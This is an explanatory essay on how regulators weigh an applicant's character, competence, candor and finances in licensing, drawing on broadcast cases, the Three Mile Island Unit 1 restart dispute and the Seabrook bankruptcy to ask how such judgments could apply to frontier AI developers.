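# Character, competence and honesty as conditions for a license, from nuclear plants and broadcasters to frontier AI developers

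## What regulators judge besides the design

A license is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The authority that issues licenses can also refuse them, attach conditions to them, and suspend or revoke them. In licensed fields such as nuclear power, aviation, broadcasting and casino gambling, the regulator usually judges the applicant as well as its equipment. Officials ask whether the applicant is competent, has enough money, tells the truth and will probably obey the rules, and they treat its past conduct as evidence. Since 2023, legislators and policy researchers have proposed licenses for the companies that train the most capable AI models, which raises the same questions about those companies.

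The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". An airline's certificate is therefore a license under the Act.

### Approving a machine and approving its operator

A regulator can approve a design without knowing who will use it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator of civilian reactors, does this when it certifies a standard plant design. The agency's *Design certification* defines this approval as independent of any site or any application to build or operate a plant. The approval lasts 40 years, and the Commission can renew it for 40 more. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The FAA's *How it Works* describes a type certificate as approval of an aircraft's design and a production certificate as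 approval to manufacture it.

Neither certificate allows anyone to sell tickets. To carry passengers, a company needs safety authority from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and economic authority from the Office of the Secretary of Transportation, whose staff decide whether the company is fit to be an airline. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Air Carriers* explains how they decide, and almost none of it concerns aircraft.

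When regulators approve a design, they find that it will be safe enough if people build and run it as specified. They review the operator to judge whether that will happen. This review relies on the company's past conduct, which can't be repeated as a check the way a stress calculation can. An organization can also change while its machines stay the same, so the Department of Transportation wants prompt notice when an airline changes owners, replaces much of its management or files for bankruptcy protection. Similarly, nobody may transfer a reactor license, even indirectly by selling control of the company that holds it, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent.

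The rule for reactor operating licenses combines the two inquiries. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find that the plant is substantially complete and conforms to its permit. It must also find "reasonable assurance" that the licensee can operate without endangering the public and will comply with the regulations. Reasonable assurance is the US nuclear standard of proof, and it requires enough confidence, short of certainty. Safe operation depends on the plant and the skill of the staff, and compliance depends on what sort of organization holds the license. The rule requires findings on technical and financial qualification but no separate finding on character, which the Commission considers when judging whether the licensee will comply. The commissioners drew that link themselves in their *Memorandum and Order*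 (1985) on restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1.

### Competence, money and character

Federal law requires applicants for nuclear and broadcast licenses to provide information about themselves, including their character. Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *License applications*, requires applicants to supply what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs to judge "the technical and financial qualifications of the applicant, the character of the applicant" and any other qualifications it thinks appropriate. Section 308(b) of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for license*, has a similar list for radio and television stations: "citizenship, character, and financial, technical, and other qualifications of the applicant". Both statutes let the regulator keep reviewing these qualifications during the life of a license, because it can demand further written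 statements and use them to decide whether to revoke the license.

Competence means having the staff, skills, resources and organization to do the licensed activity safely. A new airline with sound aircraft lacks competence if its managers have only ever run hotels, even if they are honest.

Financial qualification is proof that the applicant can pay for safe operation and, where the law requires it, for closing down afterwards. The same airline would fail on this ground if it had experienced managers but only enough money for six weeks of fuel and wages. Regulators check finances partly for safety, since a company short of cash has a reason to put off maintenance. The Department of Transportation requires a third party to verify a new airline's capital. The nuclear rules exempt electric utilities from the financial finding when they apply to operate a commercial reactor, and the Commission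 kept that exemption in its new reactor rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial qualifications* (2026).

Character, or integrity, is an organization's candor, truthfulness, willingness to obey rules and acceptance of responsibility for safety, judged from its conduct. An airline with able managers and plenty of money would fail this test if those managers had falsified maintenance logs at their last company. In *ATX Inc v. United States Department of Transportation* (OpenJurist), an administrative law judge held in 1993 that a would-be airline lacked a proper "compliance disposition", largely because of its own failure to comply. Certified airlines must keep meeting the test. Boston-Maine Airways had lost its certificate under the same three headings of skill, money and compliance when its case came before a federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit 2009).

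The qualities are easy to confuse because the same facts can bear on several of them. *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, a late-1950s study by a law professor named Brown, gives an invented example. A broadcasting company reports $10,000 in paid-in cash and three shareholders named Doe, Moe and Roe. It has only $1,000 in the bank, and Moe and Roe are fronts for a man named Woe. A loan might fix the $9,000 shortfall, which is a financial problem, but not the false application, which is a character problem.

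Character is also by far the hardest of these qualities to define. Brown called it an "amorphous" trait that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had never tried to define in full. One judge of the period defined it to include sportsmanship and altruism. Regulators have mostly settled for what they can check, which is whether the applicant has broken the law or deceived an agency.

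### Why past conduct counts

A regulator might examine an applicant's record to predict what the applicant will do next, to decide how much to trust the evidence it has submitted, or to punish it. These purposes require different facts, though officials and courts often conflate them. A single broadcasting case illustrates all three.

Michael Rice owned three companies that ran five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. In 1994 a court convicted him on twelve felony counts of sexually abusing five children. After his arrest, the companies had assured the FCC that he no longer had any part in running the stations, but a hearing found that he had been directing managers and helping to make programming and staffing decisions. The FCC revoked the licenses, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Garland, 2000).

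The companies argued that Rice's crimes had nothing to do with broadcasting. The FCC answered that a conviction helps predict whether a licensee will obey its rules. Since 1990 it had treated any felony conviction as relevant to that prediction, though not as automatically disqualifying. The factors it listed as possible mitigation also help with the prediction: how deliberate, frequent, recent and serious the misconduct was, whether owners or managers took part, what anyone did to put it right, and how well the licensee had otherwise complied. If the people responsible have left and their successors have behaved well for years, the old record is less predictive.

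Rice's crimes alone are fairly weak evidence that he would misbehave as a broadcaster, since people who break one kind of law may obey others. Brown recounts an earlier case that illustrates the difficulty. J. S. Love, a hotel owner in Biloxi, Mississippi, openly ignored the state's prohibition law but still received a radio license in 1947, because most of the commissioners thought his community had given up on the law. When he applied for a television license about ten years later, Mississippi was collecting a ten per cent tax on goods whose sale it prohibited. A hearing examiner held that Love's persistent violations must have eroded his character, despite what the governor and a law school dean testified about his reputation. The Commission disagreed and saw no question of character.

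The false reports about Rice were much stronger evidence, and they bear on credibility. Garland described broadcast regulation as "largely self-policing" because the FCC relies on what licensees tell it. In 1991 the companies reported that Rice had no managerial, policy or consultative role. Their 1992 report left out the word "consultative" but declared that his status had not changed. In court they argued that the missing word had put the FCC on notice. Garland replied that only a suspicious, line-by-line comparison of the two filings would have caught the omission, and that the FCC had no reason at the time to make one.

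To judge an applicant's honesty, a regulator needs to know what the applicant said, what it knew at the time, and whether it meant to deceive. How important the hidden fact was matters much less. In an older case, a manager of the station WOKO had concealed that a CBS vice president held 24 per cent of the stock. Nobody showed that the FCC would have objected to him as a shareholder, but the Supreme Court still let the FCC refuse to renew the license, because "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed". One deliberate lie can therefore hurt a company's chances of keeping a license more than a series of violations that it reported promptly.

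**Punishment** is for past conduct. It requires proof of an offence, a judgment of how much blame attaches to it, and a proportionate penalty. Rice's companies claimed that losing their licenses was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment. Garland rejected the claim on the ground that the FCC revokes a license because the conduct indicates that the holder is no longer qualified, not to make it suffer. This distinction matters even though the licensee loses its stations either way. If a company dismisses the managers who lied and opens its files, the forecast of its conduct improves and its word becomes easier to accept, except in documents those managers prepared. But what the company deserves for the original lie hasn't changed, and a regulator who refuses the license for that reason alone is punishing it, even if the regulator doesn't call it punishment.

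The FCC has struggled for decades with how much proof of misconduct to require. In 1951 it announced that it would consider an applicant's conduct whether or not a court had ruled on it. By 1986 it had narrowed the inquiry because the results were inconsistent. For misconduct outside broadcasting, it would generally consider only wrongdoing that a court or agency had already found, and mainly cases involving dishonesty. In 1990 it expanded the inquiry to include all felony convictions. The narrower approach will miss some real misconduct, but Brown had shown that without it, rivals for the same license raised remote and far-fetched accusations against each other, and the Commission itself began asking about radical political associations.

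### Who loses when the evidence runs out

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. U.S. Labor Department judges used to rule for workers who claimed benefits for injury or illness when the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that under the Administrative Procedure Act, the party asking for an order loses in such cases.

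In licensing, the applicant normally bears the burden of proof. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Burden of proof* rule places it on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of the hearing proceeding; burden of proof* likewise requires broadcast applicants to produce the evidence and persuade the FCC, unless the order that sets up the hearing provides otherwise. The burden can shift once a license exists, because an agency that wants to revoke it is then the one seeking an order. Doubtful evidence that would have kept a newcomer from getting a license may therefore leave an established operator in place.

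The burden of proof matters more when the applicant produces most of the evidence. Suppose a company runs forty safety tests and submits only the thirty good results. If the regulator has to prove danger, leaving out the other ten doesn't hurt the application, so the company has good reason to withhold them. If the company has to prove safety, a regulator who knows that results are missing can refuse the license until the company submits them. But the burden of proof doesn't help a regulator who is unaware that anything is missing. To find out, the regulator needs either the applicant's candor or some way to investigate for itself.

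### Frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what the public knows about safety at these companies comes from documents the companies write themselves. In a *safety framework*, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. In a *system card*, published with a particular model, the developer reports the tests it ran, the results, the faults it knows about and the safeguards it added. A reader can compare the two documents, much as the FCC might have compared the two reports about Rice, to see whether the company did what it promised.

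The comparison is only as reliable as the documents. The developer usually chooses the tests and decides how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and it may test versions of the model that the public never gets. Outsiders can check some claims by probing a model after release, but they normally can't examine a version without its safeguards. They know even less about incidents, because when a model misbehaves inside the company, the record is in the company's own logs and there may be no outside victim to complain. Internal use is even harder to see, since a developer can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Some companies give independent evaluators access, but where no law requires this, the developer decides how much they see.

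In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) argued for licenses at each stage of a model's life, from the data center through training to release. His proposed conditions covered security against theft, testing for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release. They concern what a developer should do with its current model and don't cover whether it kept its earlier promises or told the authorities the truth. Smith also wrote that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy and noted that leading developers had discovered new capabilities and safety problems after deployment. He added that expertise in the field was concentrated in industry and academia, which left government with a knowledge gap.

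Those weaknesses are a reason to give the developer's record more weight than a reactor operator's. A nuclear regulator can certify a reactor design and then judge who will run it, but a regulator that cannot yet certify an AI model has to rely more on the people who built it. An honest developer can still be wrong about its own model, though, and a record of candor won't turn a poor test into a good one. A regulator would therefore need to know what it can learn from a record and what it must find out by other means. When officials in other industries had to decide whether to let an organization with a flawed past operate, what did they count as evidence, and how much difference did it make? Could the same kind of judgment work for a company that trains frontier AI?

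## Three Mile Island Unit 1: a six-year dispute over an operator's integrity

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suffered the worst accident in US commercial nuclear power. Unit 1, the reactor next to it, was undamaged. Its operator, Metropolitan Edison, had shut it down for refueling in February. On July 2 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut down until a public hearing could establish whether it was safe to run.

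The commissioners expected to decide in about a year whether Unit 1 could restart, but they took nearly six. Corroded steam generators caused some of the delay, but much of it came from evidence that people at the plant had cheated on exams and falsified safety records. In May 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1985) allowed the restart in order CLI-85-9. By then its hearing officers had sat for over 155 days and heard thirteen parties, including the state of Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local group called Three Mile Island Alert. The commissioners wrote that they had never examined a utility's management so extensively.

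Several bodies inside the agency worked on the case and often disagreed. A Licensing Board of one lawyer and two scientists heard the evidence. An Appeal Board reviewed its decisions, and the five commissioners could overrule both. The agency's technical staff assessed the company separately.

### From competence to integrity

In March 1980 the commissioners told the Licensing Board to ask whether Metropolitan Edison had the staff, resources and organization to run Unit 1 safely, whether the accident had revealed management failings that the company had to fix first, and whether it could run one reactor while cleaning up the other. They added 13 narrower questions, such as how the company's record of infractions compared with the rest of the industry's. Nearly all the questions concerned competence. The commissioners admitted that they had no standards for judging even that, and told the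 board to use its own judgment.

Integrity became an issue later, as evidence of dishonesty came out. In decision ALAB-772, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Atomic Safety and Licensing Appeal Board (1984) traced the authority to consider integrity to the Atomic Energy Act's use of the word "character", which Congress had left undefined. The judges looked up "character" and "integrity" in Webster's dictionary and in Roget's Thesaurus, which lists both as synonyms for probity and virtue. They still found management competence a "slippery concept".

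### Cheating, false records and a disputed message

Investigators had blamed the accident partly on poor operator training, so the commissioners required Unit 1's operators to retake their license exams. Two shift supervisors, identified only as O and W, cheated on the exams of April 1981. They had also cheated extensively on the company's own tests, as had two reactor operators. A Special Master, a judge appointed to hear this part of the case, concluded that senior managers had not encouraged the cheating or known of it at the time, but he held them responsible for the negative attitude toward exams that had led to it.

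The accusations reached as high as Michael Ross, the manager of operations at Unit 1. A former employee said Ross had boasted of getting a federal examiner to broaden the answer key and of keeping the proctor out of the exam room. Ross replied that he had probably said something similar, but only to raise morale, and that the changes had matched the key to what the operators had been taught. The Special Master did not believe him, as the Appeal Board recounted, but Ross kept his post.

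An earlier incident did more damage to the company's credibility. In July 1979 James Floyd, the supervisor of operations at Unit 2, handed in requalification exam answers that another operator had written. A senior manager sent the company's lawyer a memo about the "handwriting problem" and pointed out that the draft letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not mention that part of the exam. In its letter of August 3, the company falsely certified that Floyd had met the requirements. It did not tell the agency what had happened until two years later, after investigators had started looking into other cheating.

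The falsified safety records dated from before the accident. Every 72 hours, operators at Unit 2 had to measure how much water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. If the unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute, they had to begin shutting the reactor down. Harold Hartman, a control room operator, said that in the months before the accident it had been hard to get a passing result. He and his colleagues repeated the test until they got one and threw away the failing results. They also added water or hydrogen to a tank during the test, which made the calculated leak look smaller. A federal inspector discovered the practice in October 1978 and warned the company. According to the US Attorney, the company changed nothing and later sent investigators memos that set out proper procedures but had never reached the operators.

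Hartman described all this to the agency's staff in May 1979, but they did not investigate until he repeated it on television in March 1980. They stopped a month later, when the Department of Justice opened a criminal inquiry. The Licensing Board therefore held its 1981 hearings without examining the leak tests and approved the company's management subject to the outcome of the criminal inquiry. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal count and, without admitting guilt, no contest to six more. The court convicted it on all seven.

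The last dispute concerned a single sentence in a mailgram from Herman Dieckamp, the president of Metropolitan Edison's parent company, General Public Utilities (GPU), to Congressman Morris Udall. On the day of the accident, hydrogen burned or exploded inside the containment building, and the pressure there jumped from about 3 to 28 pounds per square inch. That much hydrogen is a sign of a damaged reactor core. In May 1979 the *New York Times* reported Floyd's claim that people in the control room had known about serious core damage two days before anyone announced it. The next day Dieckamp wrote to Udall that there was "no evidence" that anyone had interpreted the pressure spike as core damage at the time, or that anyone had withheld information.

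If Dieckamp knew that was false, the head of the parent company had misled Congress. The Licensing Board had accepted the agency inspectors' conclusion that he believed it. The Appeal Board thought the inspectors had given too little reasoning and ordered a hearing. It did not suggest that Dieckamp had lied, and it doubted that anyone would remember much after five years.

### The integrity test

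The commissioners had already said in 1980, in a case about the South Texas plant that Houston Lighting and Power was building, that a company could lose its license for bad character. They cited at least 12 investigations in two and a half years, alleged threats against the people who inspected the work, and apparent false statements in the plant's safety report. In that decision, CLI-80-32, they held that "abdication of responsibility or abdication of knowledge" could be an "independent and sufficient basis" for denying or revoking a license. A company can therefore lose its license even if its reactor is sound and its engineers are skilled, and it can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know what was happening on its own site.

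A licensing board completed the rule in LBP-84-13, a later decision on the South Texas plant, issued in 1984. It said an applicant whose character was once unsatisfactory can still qualify if it shows a "reformed and adequate present character". The plant's reactors got their operating licenses later in the decade.

In CLI-85-9 the commissioners turned these ideas into a general test with four elements. They asked whether there was reasonable assurance that the licensee had enough character to run the plant safely and obey the agency's rules.

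- **Connection to safety.** Conduct counts if it has a "rational connection to the safe operation of a nuclear power plant". The conduct of employees counts as the company's, since a company can act only through people.
- **Relevant traits.** The conduct must also say something about the licensee's candor, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules, or acceptance of responsibility for public health and safety.
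- **Pattern.** Officials should generally not judge acts in isolation. They should look at the whole pattern of relevant behavior.
- **Corrective action.** That pattern includes what the licensee did to put things right.

The first element, a connection to safety, helped the company a great deal, because the commissioners came to apply it only to the people currently in charge of safety. Falsifying leak tests plainly has a connection to safety, but in 1985 the commissioners held that the episode had "no significance" for Unit 1 because the people who might have taken part would not be running it. They treated the mailgram in the same way. By then Dieckamp had stepped down as head of GPU Nuclear, the subsidiary that now ran GPU's reactors, and had no part in daily operations. The commissioners would not wait for the Licensing Board to decide whether he had told the truth, and said they would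 not consider shutting the plant even if the board found wrongdoing.

The findings on the four traits were mixed. The commissioners criticized the company for its early reluctance, in a few instances, to admit the cheating and discipline those responsible. They also faulted it for several breaches of procedure at both units and for the harassment of Richard Parks, an engineer who had complained about safety during the cleanup of Unit 2. In the company's favor, the Licensing Board had found in May 1985 that managers now accepted their responsibility for the cheating. Most important to the commissioners, they saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone then in charge of GPU Nuclear had personally done wrong.

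They gave the pattern of conduct much less attention. The order has a long chronology of the allegations, with notes on how the agency disposed of each, but they weighed the allegations together in only a few paragraphs. The agency's staff had done so more thoroughly the year before.

Corrective action decided the case. GPU Nuclear had taken over from Metropolitan Edison in January 1982. In August 1984 its president, Philip Clark, gave the commissioners figures on how much had changed.

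| | Metropolitan Edison, before the accident | GPU Nuclear, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees working on Unit 1 | about 315 | about 915 |
| Key personnel (managers, technical staff, licensed operators) | 127 | 435 |
| Training staff | 7 | 55 |

Of the 435 key people, 235 had joined GPU after the accident, and another 100 had worked elsewhere in GPU but never for Metropolitan Edison. The remaining 100, almost a quarter, came from Metropolitan Edison. Only one of the twelve most senior people had ever been involved with that company. Nobody disputed these figures. They are good evidence that GPU had spent money and replaced people, but much weaker evidence of honesty, because new employees can falsify tests as easily as old ones.

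The training figures are better supported, because the Licensing Board had examined the program itself. It found that instruction used to depend heavily on what the instructors happened to know, and that the company had replaced it with a structured course based on the tasks operators perform. The board's one complaint was that nobody checked how trained operators did on the job, and it ordered the company to start checking.

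GPU Nuclear had also hired outside reviewers, including Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the Navy's nuclear program, and had acted on most of their recommendations. The commissioners gave the company credit for seeking the reviews but said they had not relied on the reviewers' conclusions, because no hearing had tested them.

### The staff's verdict on the old company

*TMI-1 Restart*, a July 1984 evaluation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, judged the two companies separately. The staff held four things against Metropolitan Edison: the falsified leak tests, the cheating and earlier lapses in training, the false certification of Floyd, and the company's answer to the penalties the agency had proposed after the accident. That answer included statements that were "neither accurate nor complete" and contradicted what the company already knew. In one, the company denied breaking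 its procedure for a leaking relief valve, although its own managers had said otherwise.

The staff saw a pattern in which the company had a poor attitude toward training and testing, gave the agency unreliable information, resisted admitting violations and concealed cheating. If the staff had known this when they took their position in the restart hearings, they would probably have concluded that Metropolitan Edison did not meet the standard of reasonable assurance.

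That finding is troubling for any system that judges operators by their records. The staff had supported the company's management in those hearings, and the Licensing Board had ruled in its favor. The company passed its first integrity review partly because it had withheld some of the information reviewers needed. Much of the missing evidence came out through a whistleblower, a grand jury, and GPU's lawsuit against Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer. The lawsuit was not about licensing, but it put internal documents into a trial record that the agency's staff could read.

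The staff still recommended restart, judging that GPU Nuclear's remedies, its later performance and the record of its current leaders outweighed the old misconduct. They had few nuclear precedents. To find licensees that had lost their licenses for reasons related to character, they had to go back to the early 1960s and to firms such as X-Ray Engineering, none of which ran a power reactor. So they drew on other agencies' decisions about broadcasters and trucking companies. Except in extreme cases, those agencies had usually let a company with a bad past keep operating if it had reformed. The staff went further and wrote that "personnel changes can always cure defects in corporate character", qualifying the claim only with the word "assumedly".

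### The conditions for restart

In a preliminary order in February 1985, CLI-85-2, the commissioners imposed a condition barring anyone who had been an operator, shift foreman or shift supervisor at Unit 2 before the accident from a responsible management or operating job at Unit 1 without the commission's specific approval. The bar also covered several of Unit 2's former managers. The commissioners exempted Ross by name because investigators had concluded that he had spent little time at Unit 2 and had no part in the falsification. They also let Brian Mehler stay in his existing post.

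By barring the whole group, the agency avoided having to find out before restart which operators had falsified the tests. But this also penalized any operators in the group who had done nothing wrong. The commissioners set up a separate proceeding to determine who was responsible.

GPU Nuclear also had to keep three outside directors, who formed a Nuclear Safety and Compliance Committee. The committee had its own staff to monitor the company's reactors and was to send its reports to the agency and the public. The three men were independent of GPU but hardly independent of the nuclear industry, since they were the chief executive of another nuclear company, a professor of nuclear engineering and an energy consultant.

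The commissioners refused to impose further restrictions to address doubts about the company's integrity. Their staff had once proposed limiting Unit 1 to 25 per cent of full power at first, with federal inspectors present around the clock. The commissioners did require a gradual increase in power and extra oversight, but they said this was because the reactor had stood idle for six years. Since they had found the company trustworthy, they saw no reason to impose restrictions designed for an untrustworthy operator.

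### Can new managers cure an old record?

The commissioners required more than a change of name. *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (Stapleton, 1985), the appeal ruling on the restart, quotes the reasoning from their February order. The commissioners first asked whether the people probably to blame for the false leak tests still held responsible jobs. If so, the company had changed "only in name, not in substance", and the old misconduct still mattered. If those people had gone, they asked whether the new staff, organization and procedures gave reasonable assurance that nothing similar would happen again.

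James Asselstine, the only commissioner to vote against restart, argued that the agency had dealt with each new case of misconduct separately and let the company transfer whoever was responsible. Nobody, he said, had asked why the same company kept breaking rules. Most of the transfers were voluntary, so the company was legally free to bring many of those people back once Unit 1 was running.

Asselstine also argued that the new company was behaving like the old one. Parks, who had been an engineer with Bechtel, GPU Nuclear's contractor for the Unit 2 cleanup, said he was punished for reporting that Bechtel was ignoring safety procedures. The Department of Labor upheld his complaint. Investigators at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed the safety violations and found that GPU Nuclear's senior managers had heard about them repeatedly without holding Bechtel to account. Asselstine added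 that GPU Nuclear was the worst company in the country at proving that its electrical equipment would survive a serious accident.

Nunzio Palladino, the chairman, replied that the agency had handled the problems one by one because they had emerged that way. He considered the changes in management substantial and noted that the GPU Nuclear official most involved in the Parks affair had left. He also said that the affair was a Unit 2 matter and that the investigation had found no wider pattern of harassment.

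Palladino's reply is convincing about the leak tests but much less so about Parks. Replacing managers can resolve concerns about the old managers' misconduct, but the cleanup violations happened after the replacement, under GPU Nuclear. The same managers oversaw both units, so the fact that the violations occurred at Unit 2 does little to reduce their relevance to Unit 1.

Asselstine's other main complaint was about motive. He said the company had taken firm action on the cheating only when it realized that the issue might delay restart, and had disciplined some of those involved only to reach a settlement with Pennsylvania. He pointed out that the agency could inspect just a small part of what happens at a plant and had to trust the licensee for the rest. Regulatory pressure can produce reform, but only on problems the regulator knows about, so a company that reforms only under pressure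 is a poor candidate for that trust.

Frederick Bernthal, another commissioner, pointed out that the same management was running another reactor, at Oyster Creek, and that no commissioner had ever seriously tried to shut it down. He thought the doubts about integrity probably rested more on suspicion than on fact. One could also conclude that the agency had been too lax about Oyster Creek. Bernthal was satisfied that Unit 1 was safe and voted for restart, but he thought the agency should have held more hearings to build public confidence. In a non-binding vote in 1982, majorities in three nearby counties had opposed reopening the plant.

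Pennsylvania, Three Mile Island Alert, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a couple named Norman and Marjorie Aamodt took the case to a federal appeals court and lost by two votes to one. The majority asked whether the commissioners had acted arbitrarily or broken the law, which is a much easier test to pass than whether GPU Nuclear had good character, and it did not rule that the company did. One issue was whether leak tests at Unit 1 itself had been falsified. Investigators had found that operators conducted 38 of 645 tests improperly, though only three of the 38 would have failed if done correctly. Judge Stapleton wrote that reasonable people could disagree about whether this needed a hearing, and left the decision with the commissioners.

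The outcome depended heavily on who bore the burden of proof. Because the main hearings had closed, the opponents had to show that their new evidence was timely, raised a significant safety issue and might have changed the result. Any gap in what the agency knew therefore counted against them. Asselstine considered the same incomplete investigation of the leak tests as the majority, but put the burden on the company. He thought further hearings might well have shown GPU Nuclear to be fit, but on the evidence available it had "failed to demonstrate" that it was.

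Stapleton also corrected the commissioners' claim that their decision rested entirely on the formal record. Much of the evidence about new managers had never gone before the Licensing Board, but he accepted this because nobody disputed that the management changes had taken place. The opponents objected that the changes mattered less than the commissioners thought while Ross, Dieckamp and GPU's chairman, William Kuhns, remained. Stapleton answered that the opponents had already had the chance to question all three during the hearings.

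Judge Adams, who dissented, concentrated on the leak tests. In 1981 the agency's staff had discouraged the parties from pursuing the issue because of the criminal inquiry. After the conviction, the commissioners decided that no hearing was necessary. They had, he wrote, "transformed a postponement into a cancellation". He also thought the evidence that cleared the executives was thin, because it was largely a statement by the US Attorney at the sentencing that the evidence did "not indicate" that Kuhns, Dieckamp and others had known of the falsification. The statement was not a finding that they hadn't known. It relied on secret grand jury evidence and may have been part of the plea bargain. Several operators had told investigators that Ross was such a stickler for detail that he must have known.

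Adams had found the weakest part of the commissioners' case, which concerned senior management. They had a strong argument about the control room, because the bar on former Unit 2 staff there did not depend on anyone's word. But Dieckamp was still president of the parent company and a director of GPU Nuclear. He had read the inaccurate answer to the proposed penalties before it was sent, thought one argument in it "kind of thin", and let it go out anyway. The commissioners called this "unwise" but did not pursue it further. When the court ruled, the Licensing Board had still not decided whether his mailgram was honest.

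Unit 1 returned to service in October 1985 and operated until 2019. GPU ran it for the first 14 of those years. That record supports the commissioners' forecast that the plant would run safely. It is a weaker test of their judgment of character, because the reactor restarted with about 155 new conditions and under closer federal supervision than most reactors.

### Later limits and the present rules

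Since then the commissioners have narrowed the circumstances in which opponents can dispute a licensee's character. In 1995 a citizens' group opposed renewing the license of Georgia Tech's research reactor because of the way the university managed it. The commissioners let the challenge go ahead, but they said that allegations of poor integrity must be of more than historical interest and must bear directly on the license decision. In a 2001 case about the Millstone plant in Connecticut, they required a direct and obvious relationship between the character allegations and the license decision, and they rejected the challenge. An opponent therefore can't use a routine license amendment to challenge a company's whole history, though the agency can still raise that history itself.

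Candor is now a separate requirement, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can punish a false statement without reaching any conclusion about character. Under 10 CFR 50.9, which dates from 1987, the information a reactor licensee or applicant gives the agency, and the records the agency requires it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. A licensee that identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety must also report it within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers it. The rule does not require intent, so a company can violate it by honest mistake.

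In 1991 the agency added 10 CFR 50.5, which forbids deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee in violation, or would have if nobody had caught it. It also forbids knowingly submitting information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the agency. The rule applies to employees and contractors as well as to the company. At Three Mile Island the commissioners had kept suspect staff out of Unit 1 by putting a condition on the company's license. Under the 1991 rule they can act directly against an individual, including someone who has never held a license and has since moved to another plant.

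## Seabrook: licensing a nuclear plant whose lead owner was bankrupt

An honest operator can still run out of money. In January 1988 Public Service Company of New Hampshire filed for bankruptcy while it was seeking a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run Seabrook, a new reactor on the New Hampshire coast. The company led a group of New England owners and held about 36 per cent of the plant. The NRC licensed Seabrook in 1990 without holding a hearing on whether the company could afford to operate it.

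### Why a safety regulator looks at money

A reactor owner short of cash might put off maintenance, cut staff, or keep the reactor running when it should be shut down for repairs. If the owner goes out of business, it may leave behind a radioactive plant that somebody else has to guard and dismantle.

The NRC's predecessor began requiring proof of financial qualification in 1956 without explaining why. The NRC tried to explain the requirement in a rule of September 1984, which Wright (1984), a lawyer for its staff, sent to the parties in a Pennsylvania reactor case. The commissioners wrote that a lack of money was not a hazard in itself, because a company that couldn't afford to run its plant safely would have to shut it down. They inferred that the original drafters had, at most, "intuitively concluded" that an owner in financial trouble would be under more pressure to take shortcuts. This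 reasoning works less well for closing a plant than for running one, because a closed reactor still contains dangerous fuel but no longer earns money.

10 CFR 50.33(f) sets the financial test. An applicant for an operating license must show that it has, or has reasonable assurance of getting, the money to cover its estimated operating costs for the period of the license. It must estimate its total costs for each of the first five years and name the sources of the money. An applicant for a construction permit must do the same for construction and fuel costs. A company newly formed to build or run a plant must also disclose its legal and financial ties to its owners. In 1984 the same paragraph also covered the cost of shutting the plant down permanently. A separate provision, 50.33(k), now requires applicants to report how they will guarantee the money for decommissioning, which means closing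 the plant and cleaning up its radioactivity.

In 1978, when Seabrook's owners wanted a permit to build the plant, the commissioners said that "reasonable assurance" was a looser standard for finances than for engineering. They added that they did not normally expect a refined analysis of an applicant's ability to meet specific future costs. They found the owners financially qualified and a federal appeals court agreed, but ten years later the lead owner was bankrupt.

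### The exemption for utilities

In the 1980s most American power companies were regulated monopolies. State commissions set their prices to cover the prudent cost of providing electricity, plus a return for investors. An NRC (1997) paper gives this system as the agency's main reason for exempting utilities from financial review. If safety required more spending, the utility could raise its rates.

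After the 1978 Seabrook case, the commissioners ordered a staff study, *Generic Issue of Financial Qualifications* (Denton, 1979). The staff proposed treating any utility with regulated rates as financially qualified to operate a reactor, and to build one if it also had a good credit rating. In 1982 the commissioners went further and abolished the financial review of utilities for both construction and operation.

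Opponents sued, and in February 1984 the D.C. Circuit sent the rule back to the NRC in *New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution v. NRC*. Judge Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. When the NRC proposed the rule, it argued that utilities could recover their costs through rates and that nobody had shown a link between finances and safety, but it dropped the argument about rates from the final version. The court pointed out that if finances did not affect safety, the review was pointless for every applicant, so the agency had given no reason to exempt only utilities.

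The replacement rule, adopted that September, again relied on the argument about rates but limited the exemption to operating licenses. Utilities had recently canceled several half-built plants, which suggested that regulated rates did not guarantee the money to finish construction. The agency had better evidence that rates would cover operating costs. Its staff visited seven state utility commissions and analyzed a national survey of rate regulators. They found one case in which regulators had refused money for a supposed safety cost, a dispute in Arkansas over how much of one facility counted as safety-related.

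The D.C. Circuit upheld this version in *Coalition for the Environment, St. Louis Region v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Bork, 1986). The opponents had objected that a utility might get the money and not spend it on safety. Bork replied that this would be a problem of management integrity, not of financial qualification. The financial review had never covered how utilities spent their money.

Under the rule, the only way around the exemption was for the commissioners to waive it in special circumstances, for example if a state would not let a utility charge its customers the full cost of operating the plant.

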